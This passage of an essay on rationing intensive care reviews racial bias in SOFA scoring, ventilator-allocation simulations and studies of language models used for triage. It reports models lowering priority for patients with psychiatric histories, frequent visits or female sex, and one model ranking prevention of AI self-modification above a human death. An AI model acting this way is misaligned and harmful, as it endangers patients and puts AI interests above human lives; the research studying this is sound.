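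Six Boston hospitals scored their intensive care patients in spring 2020 in case they had to ration care. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that 15.2% of Black patients fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. The Massachusetts score ranked Black and white patients about equally well (AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78), and the researchers found no sign of poor calibration in either group. The Black patients therefore look more like the sicker group in the example. COVID-19 affected 72% of Black patients and 32% of white patients, and the racial difference in priority disappeared when the researchers looked separately at patients with and without the disease.

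However, the 15.2% is only 12 of 79 people, and it would have been six at the rate for other patients. A test on 79 patients could also easily miss poor calibration. Two Miami hospitals that scored patients in the same way found no racial difference in priority.

Still, the harm could be large in a severe shortage. The Boston researchers simulated giving ventilators only to the top priority group. Under that rule, 44% of the Black patients on ventilators and 29% of the others would have died who in fact survived.

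### Youngest first in Chicago and Rochester

Studies of a single score can't show whether another rule would treat people better. *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) compared four rules using the records of 998 Chicago-area patients. The simulation drew patients in pairs, gave one patient in each pair a ventilator and assumed that the other died. One of the four, the multiprinciple rule, combined SOFA bands with points for severe illness and used age group to break ties.

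| Rule | Survivors, all patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 31.1% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| SOFA only | 32.9% | 29% | No significant difference |
| Multiprinciple | 33.5% | 29% | 38% |
| Youngest first | 34.7% | No significant difference | 42% |

Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2, against 7.5 for both white and Hispanic patients. But when a lottery gave everyone the same chance of a ventilator, Black patients survived as often as other patients. SOFA had again overstated their risk, and fewer of them got ventilators under the rules based on it.

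The youngest-first rule saved the most people and avoided this disadvantage, but it cut survival among patients aged 80 or older from 24% under the lottery to 2.6%. Among patients under 40, survival rose from 40% to 76%.

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on 3,707 admissions to three hospitals around Rochester, New York. Two thirds of the patients did not have COVID-19. For each group, the team calculated how many more people per 1,000 patients each rule would save than a lottery, assuming one ventilator for every two patients.

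| Rule | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, illness and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Raw SOFA score | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York 2015 (SOFA bands) | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA bands and illness) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Ranking patients by age again saved the most lives. It also saved by far the most life-years, about 3,400 per 1,000 patients, compared with about 400 under New York's rule. A state would not have had to choose between lives and life-years here, although people debating the ethics often assume that it would. When there were nine ventilators for every ten patients, ranking by age saved only about five more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, so in a mild shortage a planner could reasonably give more weight to other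 things.

The racial pattern in Rochester was quite different from Chicago's. White patients had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black or Hispanic patients when they went on ventilators, and no rule disadvantaged Black patients. Herington and colleagues suspect that the area's other big hospital system may have treated more of the Black and Hispanic patients in poor health. A hospital therefore can't learn from a national study which patients its own protocol would rank last.

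New York's rule is the most even-handed in the table, but mainly because it helps Black and Hispanic patients much less. Herington and colleagues call choosing it "levelling down", which means making groups more equal by holding some of them back without doing much for the others. In 1,000 patients with Rochester's racial mix, switching to youngest first would save about 13 more Black patients and five more Hispanic patients, but about seven fewer white patients. All three groups would still do better than under a lottery.

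### Whether age may count

The youngest-first rule helped Black and Hispanic patients because they were younger on average. In Chicago, the average age was 56.0 for Hispanic patients, 61.7 for Black patients and 66.5 for white patients. If Black people fall critically ill earlier partly because of worse living conditions and medical care, a rule that ignores age also ignores one result of that disadvantage.

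Two arguments for using age lead to different rules. If the young deserve priority because they have lived fewer years, the natural rule is youngest first. If age matters only because it predicts survival, it should count alongside a patient's condition, as in the combined score that Hermsen and colleagues fitted. Their formula gives 18.1 to an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 2 and 20.3 to a 50-year-old with a SOFA score of 12, so the 80-year-old goes first. Someone who thinks it is wrong to value the old less could accept this formula and still reject youngest first.

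American law is unsettled on whether triage rules may use age. The federal guidance that led many states to drop age said that hospitals should not deny care because of stereotypes or judgments of a person's worth based on age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues point out that this guidance was not binding and that no court has tested it. They argue that the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 is more permissive than the laws on race, sex and disability. It lets a programme use age as a proxy for something it needs to know but can't practically measure, such as whether a patient will survive. Health officials have also used age to allocate COVID-19 vaccines.

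This is a good argument for a survival formula, but it doesn't obviously support a rule that ranks by age alone. It also won't satisfy people who think age should never count against a patient, as Germany's parliament did in its triage law. Even if the designers didn't intend it, an 80-year-old turned away for a high combined score has lost a ventilator largely because of age.

Adding age to SOFA does little to correct its racial error. At the St. Louis hospitals, 12.0% of Black patients' episodes of life support ended in death or a move to hospice care. SOFA alone predicted 13.6%, and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%.

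### Corrections and who pays for them

Dropping creatinine from SOFA is the simplest correction. Ashana and colleagues found that it reduced the racial miscalibration, and Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score in 2021 to reduce the bias that planners attributed to creatinine. The change also improves the ranking of patients of any race with long-standing kidney disease. In the example where Ruth has polycystic kidneys, her score falls from 8 to 5 and she returns to first place. Capping the kidney component of the score at one point would leave her at 6, still tied with Daniel under Pittsburgh's bands.

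Dropping creatinine from the score also helps a patient whose kidneys failed yesterday, who may then rank above someone more likely to live. Miller and colleagues also found that SOFA's kidney points overstated Black patients' risk, while its blood-clotting points understated it. A hospital that dropped only creatinine would therefore remove an error that hurts Black patients and keep one that helps them. The hospital could fairly argue that the change still makes the ranking more accurate, because the total score overstated Black patients' risk.

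Adjusting scores by race would correct the total directly. The Boston researchers suggest that planners consider an "equity weight or correction factor for racism". Hermsen and colleagues want a better underlying model instead. They reject using race in the score for practical, political and legal reasons, because it would explicitly put one patient ahead of another by race.

Many planners therefore prefer to adjust for neighbourhood, as Pittsburgh's 2021 policy does and as Tolchin and colleagues suggest. In the three-patient example, the deduction for Maya's address moves the ventilator from Ruth to Maya, whose chance of surviving is only half of Ruth's. This gives up a considerable chance of saving a life, although, as supporters would say, Maya's neighbourhood may be part of the reason she is so ill.

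Neighbourhood is also an imperfect substitute for race. In Boston, priority scores did not differ significantly between patients from socially vulnerable areas and other patients, even though Black patients were more often in the lowest-priority group. At Yale, patients who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, did not have significantly higher odds of a bad SOFA score after adjustment. An address bonus would compensate people for living in a deprived area. That may be worth doing in itself, but the bonus could miss many of the patients whom the score treats unfairly.

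The choice of index also affects who gets the bonus. *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* criticises the measure that Pittsburgh uses and cites research that found only a very weak link between the index and life expectancy in New York, Washington and San Francisco. A hospital in one of those cities that used the index could give the bonus to patients from the wrong neighbourhoods. Planners could reduce the effect of such errors by using neighbourhood only to break ties, as an American guideline for allocating vaccines did with a different index.

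Miller and colleagues describe another option, a reserve system. The hospital sets aside some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks patients only within each category. This guarantees a minimum level of access, and planners can openly debate how large it should be. Patients just below the cut-off in the general category are worse off, as the comparison group was when each group got 50 ventilators.

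A weighted lottery spreads that burden more widely, because everyone keeps some chance. One health system with 35 institutions used such a lottery to distribute 450 doses of an antibody drug against COVID-19. According to *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, more of the doses went to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods than under an unweighted lottery. Black patients were also more likely to be offered the drug, but less likely than white patients to accept it, so counting only offers would have overestimated how much the lottery helped.

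Simulations with Boston data give some support to the usual objection that a lottery for ventilators leads to more deaths. In the milder of two simulated shortages, a plain lottery caused 23 extra deaths and the priority score caused eight. In the severe shortage, the lottery caused 88 and the score caused 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group.

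### Fairness as a target for a program

Designers can also write fairness into the goal of a learned policy, as Li and colleagues did with a penalty that narrowed the racial gap without reducing survival. Avoiding that tradeoff isn't always possible. In the example with the sicker group, six fewer people survive under equal access, however well the program is designed.

The wording of the goal matters as much as its presence. The Rochester results show how a program choosing among the five rules would respond to three reasonable instructions:

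| Instruction | Rule chosen | Lives saved per 1,000, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | Youngest first | 29.1 |
| Make the gains of Black, Hispanic and white patients as equal as possible | New York | 13.1 |
| Make the smallest gain among those three groups as large as possible | Raw SOFA score | 16.6 |

The instruction to equalize gains gives Black patients their second-worst outcome of the five rules, even though it sounds like the fairest one for them. A program penalized for a gap between groups can reduce the penalty just as much by holding one group back as by helping another. Raising the smallest gain avoids this, but in Rochester white patients had the smallest gain under most of the rules, a result few people who call for fairness terms have in mind. A hospital would need to test the instruction on its own records before adopting it. Because the policy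 that Li and colleagues trained takes race into account, it would probably also meet the same legal objection as a race-adjusted score.

### Disabled patients and other gaps in the data

There is much less evidence about disability. Miller and colleagues, Bhavani and colleagues, and Herington and colleagues reported results by race but not by disability. Tolchin and colleagues had no disability data and called for research on how disability, psychiatric illness and unstable housing affect SOFA scores. The complaint against Arizona explained how a stable condition can raise a score, but not how often this happens or how many people would lose a ventilator because of it.

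These studies don't include even a basic comparison of learned models' predictions with observed deaths among disabled patients. If doctors have been quicker to limit treatment for disabled people, some of those patients will have died because of it, and a model fitted to their records will learn that disability predicts death. Its predictions could still look well calibrated, because those deaths really happened. Retraining the model on more records of the same kind would not correct this.

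Predictions for patients with rare conditions are also hard to test. Suppose a hospital system has records of ten ventilated patients with muscular dystrophy, and a model gives each of them a 50% risk of death. Anything from two to eight deaths would be consistent with that prediction. If their true risk was 30%, about three would die, which is within that range, so nobody could tell that the model was wrong.

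To simulate eight policies, Walsh and colleagues had to read charts by hand to decide whether patients' illnesses met each policy's definition of severe. Maryland's policy, for example, lowers a patient's priority for "advanced untreatable neuromuscular disease". The team counted only patients whose charts described advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Another hospital might include more conditions and rank different people last under the same policy. One of the team's aims is to learn whether such criteria worsen social disparities.

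Data on some racial groups are nearly as limited. The Boston study included 11 Asian patients, and the Rochester simulation included only three admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Race was also missing for 13% of the Boston patients, and Yale's clerks generally recorded it by looking at patients instead of asking them.

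## What language models do when asked to choose between patients

A severity score uses a few measurements, but a language model can read a patient's whole record, including a nurse's remark about the patient's drinking and a clerk's guess at the patient's race. Any doctor with a phone can describe two patients to a language model and ask who should go first, so these models will probably influence some rationing decisions in hospitals that never chose to use them.

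Part of a model's answer is a medical judgment about which patient is sicker or more likely to survive, and researchers can check it later against what happened. The rest depends on what the hospital wants to achieve. Newer models keep improving at the medical judgment, but the rest has no agreed answer to measure improvement against.

### Telling who is sicker

Language models were already fairly good at the medical part of choosing between patients in 2024. Healthcare Dive reported on a study in which a general-purpose model read the histories of pairs of emergency patients and picked the more urgent case 89% of the time, about as often as a physician did on a subset of the pairs.

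Nurses make mistakes too. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments. Nurses assigned the wrong triage level in 32.2% of them, usually one that was too urgent. But of the patients who turned out to need a lifesaving procedure, they identified only about two thirds as the sickest on arrival. Black patients got too low a priority about 19% more often than white patients did.

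Recent models are very good at judging from written cases which patients need emergency care. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) asked several models how likely each patient was to need it. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99.

Those figures make the models look somewhat better than they are. The test left out 384 cases in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. Each case also appeared in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, sex or other details, so the 64 emergencies probably came from only four different cases. When Yamin and colleagues added textbook cases and counted the uncertain ones as emergencies, the AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. Patients who all need a ventilator would be much harder still to tell apart.

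### From a risk to a decision

A model can estimate a risk correctly and still give bad advice. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026, caught only 48% of the clear emergencies in an earlier test. Yamin and colleagues used the same cases to study how much of this failure came from poor medical judgement and how much from how the system weighed one kind of mistake against another.

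They asked each model for a probability in one conversation and for a recommendation in another. Comparing the two across many cases shows how high the probability has to be before the model sends a patient to the emergency department. Someone who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should send the patient whenever the probability is above

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed emergency)

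If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a patient should go to hospital when the chance of needing emergency care is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. A man with a 20% chance therefore goes to hospital under the first weighting but stays at home under the second.

When given no instructions about priorities, every model except GPT-5-mini caught 94 to 100% of the clear emergencies and raised false alarms in 12 to 28% of the other cases. The weighting that best explained a model's choices varied between models and with how much the same model reasoned before answering, and a doctor could not have predicted it.

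Telling models how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms helped. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, without making more unnecessary referrals. GPT-5.4 followed the stated weighting closely. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than the prompt specified, and some models hardly changed with reasoning switched off. Priorities don't fully explain the missed emergencies, since ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's risk estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

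A ten-to-one weighting that suits an ordinary day could do harm in a shortage, when a patient flagged by mistake may take the last bed. A cut-off also applies to each patient separately, so if Ruth, Daniel and Maya are all above it, the hospital still has to choose among them.

### Labels in the record

Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested whether a stigmatising detail could change which patient a language model puts first. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to pair patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source language models chose who should go first, and did much better than chance. The researchers then added details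 to the records and asked the models again.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of added detail.

| Change to the record of the patient who later deteriorated | Effect |
|---|---|
| Frequent visits to the emergency department | Turned the choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
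| Psychiatric history | The same, in up to 9.5% |
| Stigmatising wording in place of neutral wording | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harmful shift |

The 9.4% and 9.5% figures are the worst results for any model and hospital. The pairs were close by design, so a small influence could reverse the choice. But a triage officer is most likely to want advice in close cases.

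The wording test changed the medical facts as well as the tone. One pair of phrases was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". This difference makes the result harder to excuse, because someone who injected heroin today is at greater risk of an overdose and should, if anything, get higher priority.

Race did affect urgency ratings in another experiment, described in SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026). Researchers tested 20 teams of language models, combining five open models with four ways of exchanging opinions. They gave each team the same emergency cases with and without the word "Black". The teams rated the Black patients as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and the other three showed no difference. Both findings can be right, because the Dallas researchers looked for shifts that harmed patients who later deteriorated,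 while this experiment counted any shift.

Most crisis standards give sicker patients lower priority. A model that treats the word "Black" as a sign of worse illness could therefore help Black patients on a normal day but cause them to lose a ventilator in a disaster, much as an inflated SOFA score would.

Differences by sex can be much larger. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three models, 30 times for each combination of age and sex.

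| Model | Young women sent to the emergency room | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The difference disappeared at age 65. For young women, the models usually suggested idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a tumour or other growth as a possible cause. The diagnosis is a reasonable guess for a young woman, but it doesn't justify the lower urgency, because the condition can damage her sight and doctors need a scan to rule out something worse. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for both sexes. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the size of the gap may differ for other illnesses.

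### Two patients and one kidney

These tests all have a medical answer, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested choices without one. It gave nine language models descriptions of pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney, and compared the models' answers with those people had given in earlier experiments.

In the first experiment, patients differed in age (18, 32, 55 or 90), drinks per day before diagnosis (none, one or two) and number of dependent family members (none, one or two). Nine of the 14 pairs differed in a single trait, and the other five set traits against each other. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times.

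When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models usually chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models also agreed with most people in choosing the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer.

Larger differences appeared when traits conflicted. A second experiment used eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 people and all the models agreed on the top two patients and the bottom two. For the middle four, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

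Some models always chose based on a single trait. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker. People made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. In a ventilator shortage, a model that followed DeepSeek's pattern would choose Maya, whatever Ruth's odds of survival. But skin cancer in remission is fairly mild, so the experiment doesn't show that the DeepSeek models would still choose a younger patient who was almost certain to die.

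A third experiment used cases that had divided people in earlier research. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after a transplant, and less weight to time on the waiting list and obesity. When one patient was better on every factor, models and people nearly always agreed.

### Firm answers to divided questions

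Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that it is still the relevant comparison when a single system advises everybody. In 1,000 such choices, people would pick the less popular patient about 173 times, and Llama would do so two or three times. A fixed rule is just as uniform, but a hospital adopts it openly and patients can read it.

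The models also rarely declined to choose. In one version of the experiment, they could answer that the hospital should flip a coin. People regularly chose this option. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than any other model, but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but all the models still rarely chose it.

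In these experiments, the last wording comes closest to testing whether a model would hand back a ventilator decision. If the model asked for more information, the officer might phone the ward and learn of a refusal like Ruth's that isn't in the chart. A confident recommendation probably wouldn't prompt that call.

Language models predict people's choices somewhat better after training on examples of them. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 76.7% of the test choices correctly, up from 58.0% before fine-tuning. A simple decision tree fitted to the same training choices reached 77.6%, so a hospital that wanted to copy people's priorities on a few known traits could do so equally well with a rule anyone can read.

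When coin flips were allowed, Qwen improved from 45.2% to 65.8%. The fine-tuned models had learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

### Rankings that go in a circle

A hospital that must rank 30 patients can ask a model to compare them two at a time. This works only if the model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model chooses Ruth over Daniel, Daniel over Maya, and Maya over Ruth. If a triage officer compares two of them and then compares the chosen patient with the third, the final choice depends entirely on which pair the officer compares first.

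| First comparison | Second comparison | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth beats Daniel | Maya beats Ruth | Maya |
| Daniel beats Maya | Ruth beats Daniel | Ruth |
| Maya beats Ruth | Daniel beats Maya | Daniel |

A numerical score can't produce such a circle, because if Ruth's score is better than Daniel's and Daniel's is better than Maya's, then Ruth's is better than Maya's.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted circles in the rankings of three small open models. The models compared households seeking homeless services in St. Louis and patients at a Boston emergency department. A standard measure called the coefficient of consistency is

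ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ largest possible number)

so 1 means that every answer fits a single order, and 0 means as many circles as possible. In a large group, the share of all triples that are circular is about (1 − ζ) ÷ 4.

| Model | ζ, emergency patients | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | about 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.84 | about 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | about 4.5% |

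Results for homeless services were similar, with ζ between about 0.79 and 0.93. Random answers would make 25% of triples circular, so the models' choices were far from random. Still, comparing all 500 emergency patients with one another would produce about half a million circular triples, even with Llama.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular choices stayed about the same as the group of patients grew. If a model contradicted itself only when two patients were almost equally urgent, that share should fall, because most patients in a large group differ widely in urgency. This suggests that some of the contradictions involve people whose needs differ a lot, which is more worrying than inconsistency about near-ties.

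Repeating the whole process changed the order somewhat. About 5% of pairs of emergency patients switched order between two runs, partly because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs. The models also occasionally named one patient while their explanation supported the other, so an officer who read only the explanation could have sent the wrong patient. The researchers had to use a second model to extract the decision.

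A consistent model can still be unfair. One that always put frequent visitors last would have a perfect ζ.

### What a life is worth, and to which prompt

Some researchers have tried to measure how much value a model's choices put on different people's lives. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. For each kind of outcome, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

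U(N) = a × ln N + b

where N is the number of people, and a and b come from the model's choices. They could then calculate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to a given number in another. By this method, GPT-4o valued American lives significantly below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

The calculation can turn a small preference into a large ratio. In a hypothetical case, saving one person has a value of 1.0 in country A and 1.6 in country B. If a is 0.5 for country A, saving e^(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about 3.3, people there has the same value as saving one in country B. If a is 0.25, the number rises to about 11, even though the preference for saving one person in B over one in A is the same.

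The models' answers also depend on how the question is asked. Critics who reworded it found much weaker preferences between nationalities, and GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally when it could choose a neutral answer. A model that must pick someone will show some pattern, even if it would treat everyone alike when given the option.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences change with the task they are given. Five models chose between 50 outcomes with no stated task, and again as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences hardly changed, and models still preferred saving a life to receiving money. But the exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model treated as equal in value to another, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate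 across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, a figure that covers money, animals and AI as well as human lives. The exchange rate between money and a human life nearly doubled from one task to another.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. This happened for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

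These results make it hard to say that a model has one fixed set of values. They are also poor evidence of what a model would do in a hospital, since none of the five tasks resembled triage. Even if a model valued lives equally in a laboratory, a hospital can't assume it will do so with the hospital's own prompt and patient records.

### How old the tested models are

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Most of the models in these experiments are much weaker.

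| Study | Models tested | Approximate age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 | One and a half to three years |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | Two to two and a half years, and very small |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under a year for Claude, two years or more for Llama |
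| Wong | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini | Under a year, but below the best of their time |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5-mini and 5.4, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | About six months for Claude Fable 5 |

Newer models have probably fixed some of the failures. A much stronger model should contradict itself less often than one small enough to run on a single graphics card, and should be better at noticing that a frequent visitor is seriously ill. Someone would have to repeat the tests to be sure, because Wong found a large gap between the sexes in models less than a year old.

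Other failures may not shrink as models improve. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, changing the task had the most effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, and the least on the smallest Llama. In emergency triage, even models that were excellent at estimating risk weighed mistakes differently when they weren't told how to weigh them.

Even with a perfect forecast, the hospital would have to decide what it wants to achieve before it could choose between Ruth, Daniel and Maya. Fine-tuning a model on people's choices, or matching it to a trusted medic's profile, only changes whose priorities it follows. The people in the kidney experiments came mainly from Western, educated populations, and a hospital elsewhere might not want their views on drinking to decide who lives. The most capable models can, however, follow a stated priority more closely. GPT-5.4 did so whether the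 prompt said that a missed emergency was ten times as bad as a false alarm or a tenth as bad.

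## Who answers for the decision

People who tell a model what to prioritise can choose badly, and somebody then has to answer for the result. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a Californian hospital group and medical school, used a formula to rank its staff for the first COVID-19 vaccines. The formula was far simpler than a language model, but managers still blamed "the algorithm" when the ranking went wrong.

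### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford had 5,000 doses for the first wave. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors still in training, were on the list, though many treated COVID-19 patients every day. According to the chief residents, the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, and the highest scores went first, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) describes the first four inputs below, and The Stanford Daily adds the last:

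- age, with points for the oldest and youngest staff (roughly, over 65 and under 25)
- how common COVID-19 was in the person's job and department
- the share of people in that job and department who tested positive
- the job's share of all the COVID-19 tests that Stanford had collected
- state public health guidelines

Residents rotate between units, so they had no assigned location to enter. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that residents said this gave them zero points. Most were also too old to get points for youth and far too young to get them for older age.

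An example with invented weights shows how the two problems combined. Suppose age and department are worth up to one point each. A 66-year-old professor who sees patients by video gets 1 for age and 0.6 for a busy department, or 1.6 in total. A 29-year-old resident who puts COVID-19 patients on ventilators gets 0 for age, and also 0 for department because the resident's location is blank. Filling in the location could raise the resident's score to at most 1, which is still below the professor's 1.6.

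Leaving the location blank was a mistake, but the weight given to age reflected a choice. Ross and Brodwin (2020) explain in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that the formula seems to have been designed to prevent deaths more than infections, which favours older staff. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, pointed out that other weights would have put other groups last.

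A simple test would have exposed both problems. Andrew Beam of Harvard told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to staff, asked them to enter their details and checked who ranked highest. Mary Leonard, the chair of paediatrics, wrote that the formula put most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders hadn't realised almost none would be in the first 5,000.

News reports didn't identify who had approved the formula, and Stanford declined to discuss it with the San Francisco Chronicle. The chief residents wrote that leaders found the error on Tuesday 15 December and released the list unchanged two days later. Sehgal said that drafts meant for review had become public and that people had taken them as final. He would not say whether leaders already knew of an error. That Friday, a manager told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", but in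 its official statement the same day Stanford took "complete responsibility". One resident told NPR that people had reviewed the results several times and that whoever approved them was responsible (*Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*, Michigan Public, 2020).

Stanford then dropped the formula. It asked department heads to list the people at highest risk, and its new plan sorted staff by exposure at work. Division chiefs and other leaders decided that faculty members on the original list would wait until front-line doctors in training had their doses. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

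### The responsibility gap

In Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies bias in medical algorithms, said of Stanford's case that people who design an algorithm should not hide behind "an error in the algorithm." That is hard to dispute when people wrote every rule. A learned model is a harder case, because its designers choose the data and the training method but not the individual weights.

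The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally blame people for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. Nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do, so it will make some harmful decisions that no person could have foreseen or controlled. Because the machine can't be blamed either, nobody is responsible for those decisions.

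Opponents reply that a hospital is responsible because it knows, when it switches the system on, that the system will fail some patients, even if it can't foresee which ones. Similarly, a driver with untested brakes is responsible for hitting someone, even though the driver couldn't predict whom. By this argument, an owner's responsibility increases as the system becomes less predictable.

This works well against a careless hospital. But suppose a hospital tests a model thoroughly, finds that it saves more lives than any alternative, and adopts it. The model then turns away a patient whom any experienced doctor would have treated. The hospital was right to adopt the model and nobody was careless, so it is hard to say who deserves blame.

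I would not call that a complete gap, though, because the patient's family may want several things besides someone to blame.

A patient's family may want an explanation, a correction that protects the next patient, or compensation, and a hospital can owe them all of these even if it did nothing blameworthy. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci similarly distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in people's ability to explain and account for what a system did.

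The seriousness of the problem depends on the system. SOFA leaves no gap, because anyone can recalculate the score. With a learned model, a hospital can know the error rate but not which patient the model will misjudge next. With a language model, the hospital may not even know what priorities shape the output. When Yamin and colleagues gave models no instructions about priorities, the weight a model put on missed emergencies changed with how much it reasoned. A hospital that leaves those priorities unstated has still made a choice, and people can fairly ask the hospital about it.

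### The last person in the chain

In practice, blame often falls on whoever acted last. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The triage officer could easily become one. In the earlier example, an officer who had one minute for each of 60 recommendations missed 5.4 of the six mistakes. The officer's name would be on every missed mistake, although managers had set the pace and bought the program.

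An officer can also use the program to escape responsibility. Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied this temptation in *Trusting machines with morality*, which reports two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant considered a default donation of $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and an alternative donation of $7 to give seven children vitamin A. In the versions with real consequences, the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

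Before choosing, participants could hand over the decision and never learn the outcome. Some could hand it to an AI and others to another participant.

| Experiment | Delegated when the option was AI | Delegated when the option was a person |
|---|---|---|
| First (800 people, mostly students) | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second (Germany and the US), all participants | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
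| Second, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

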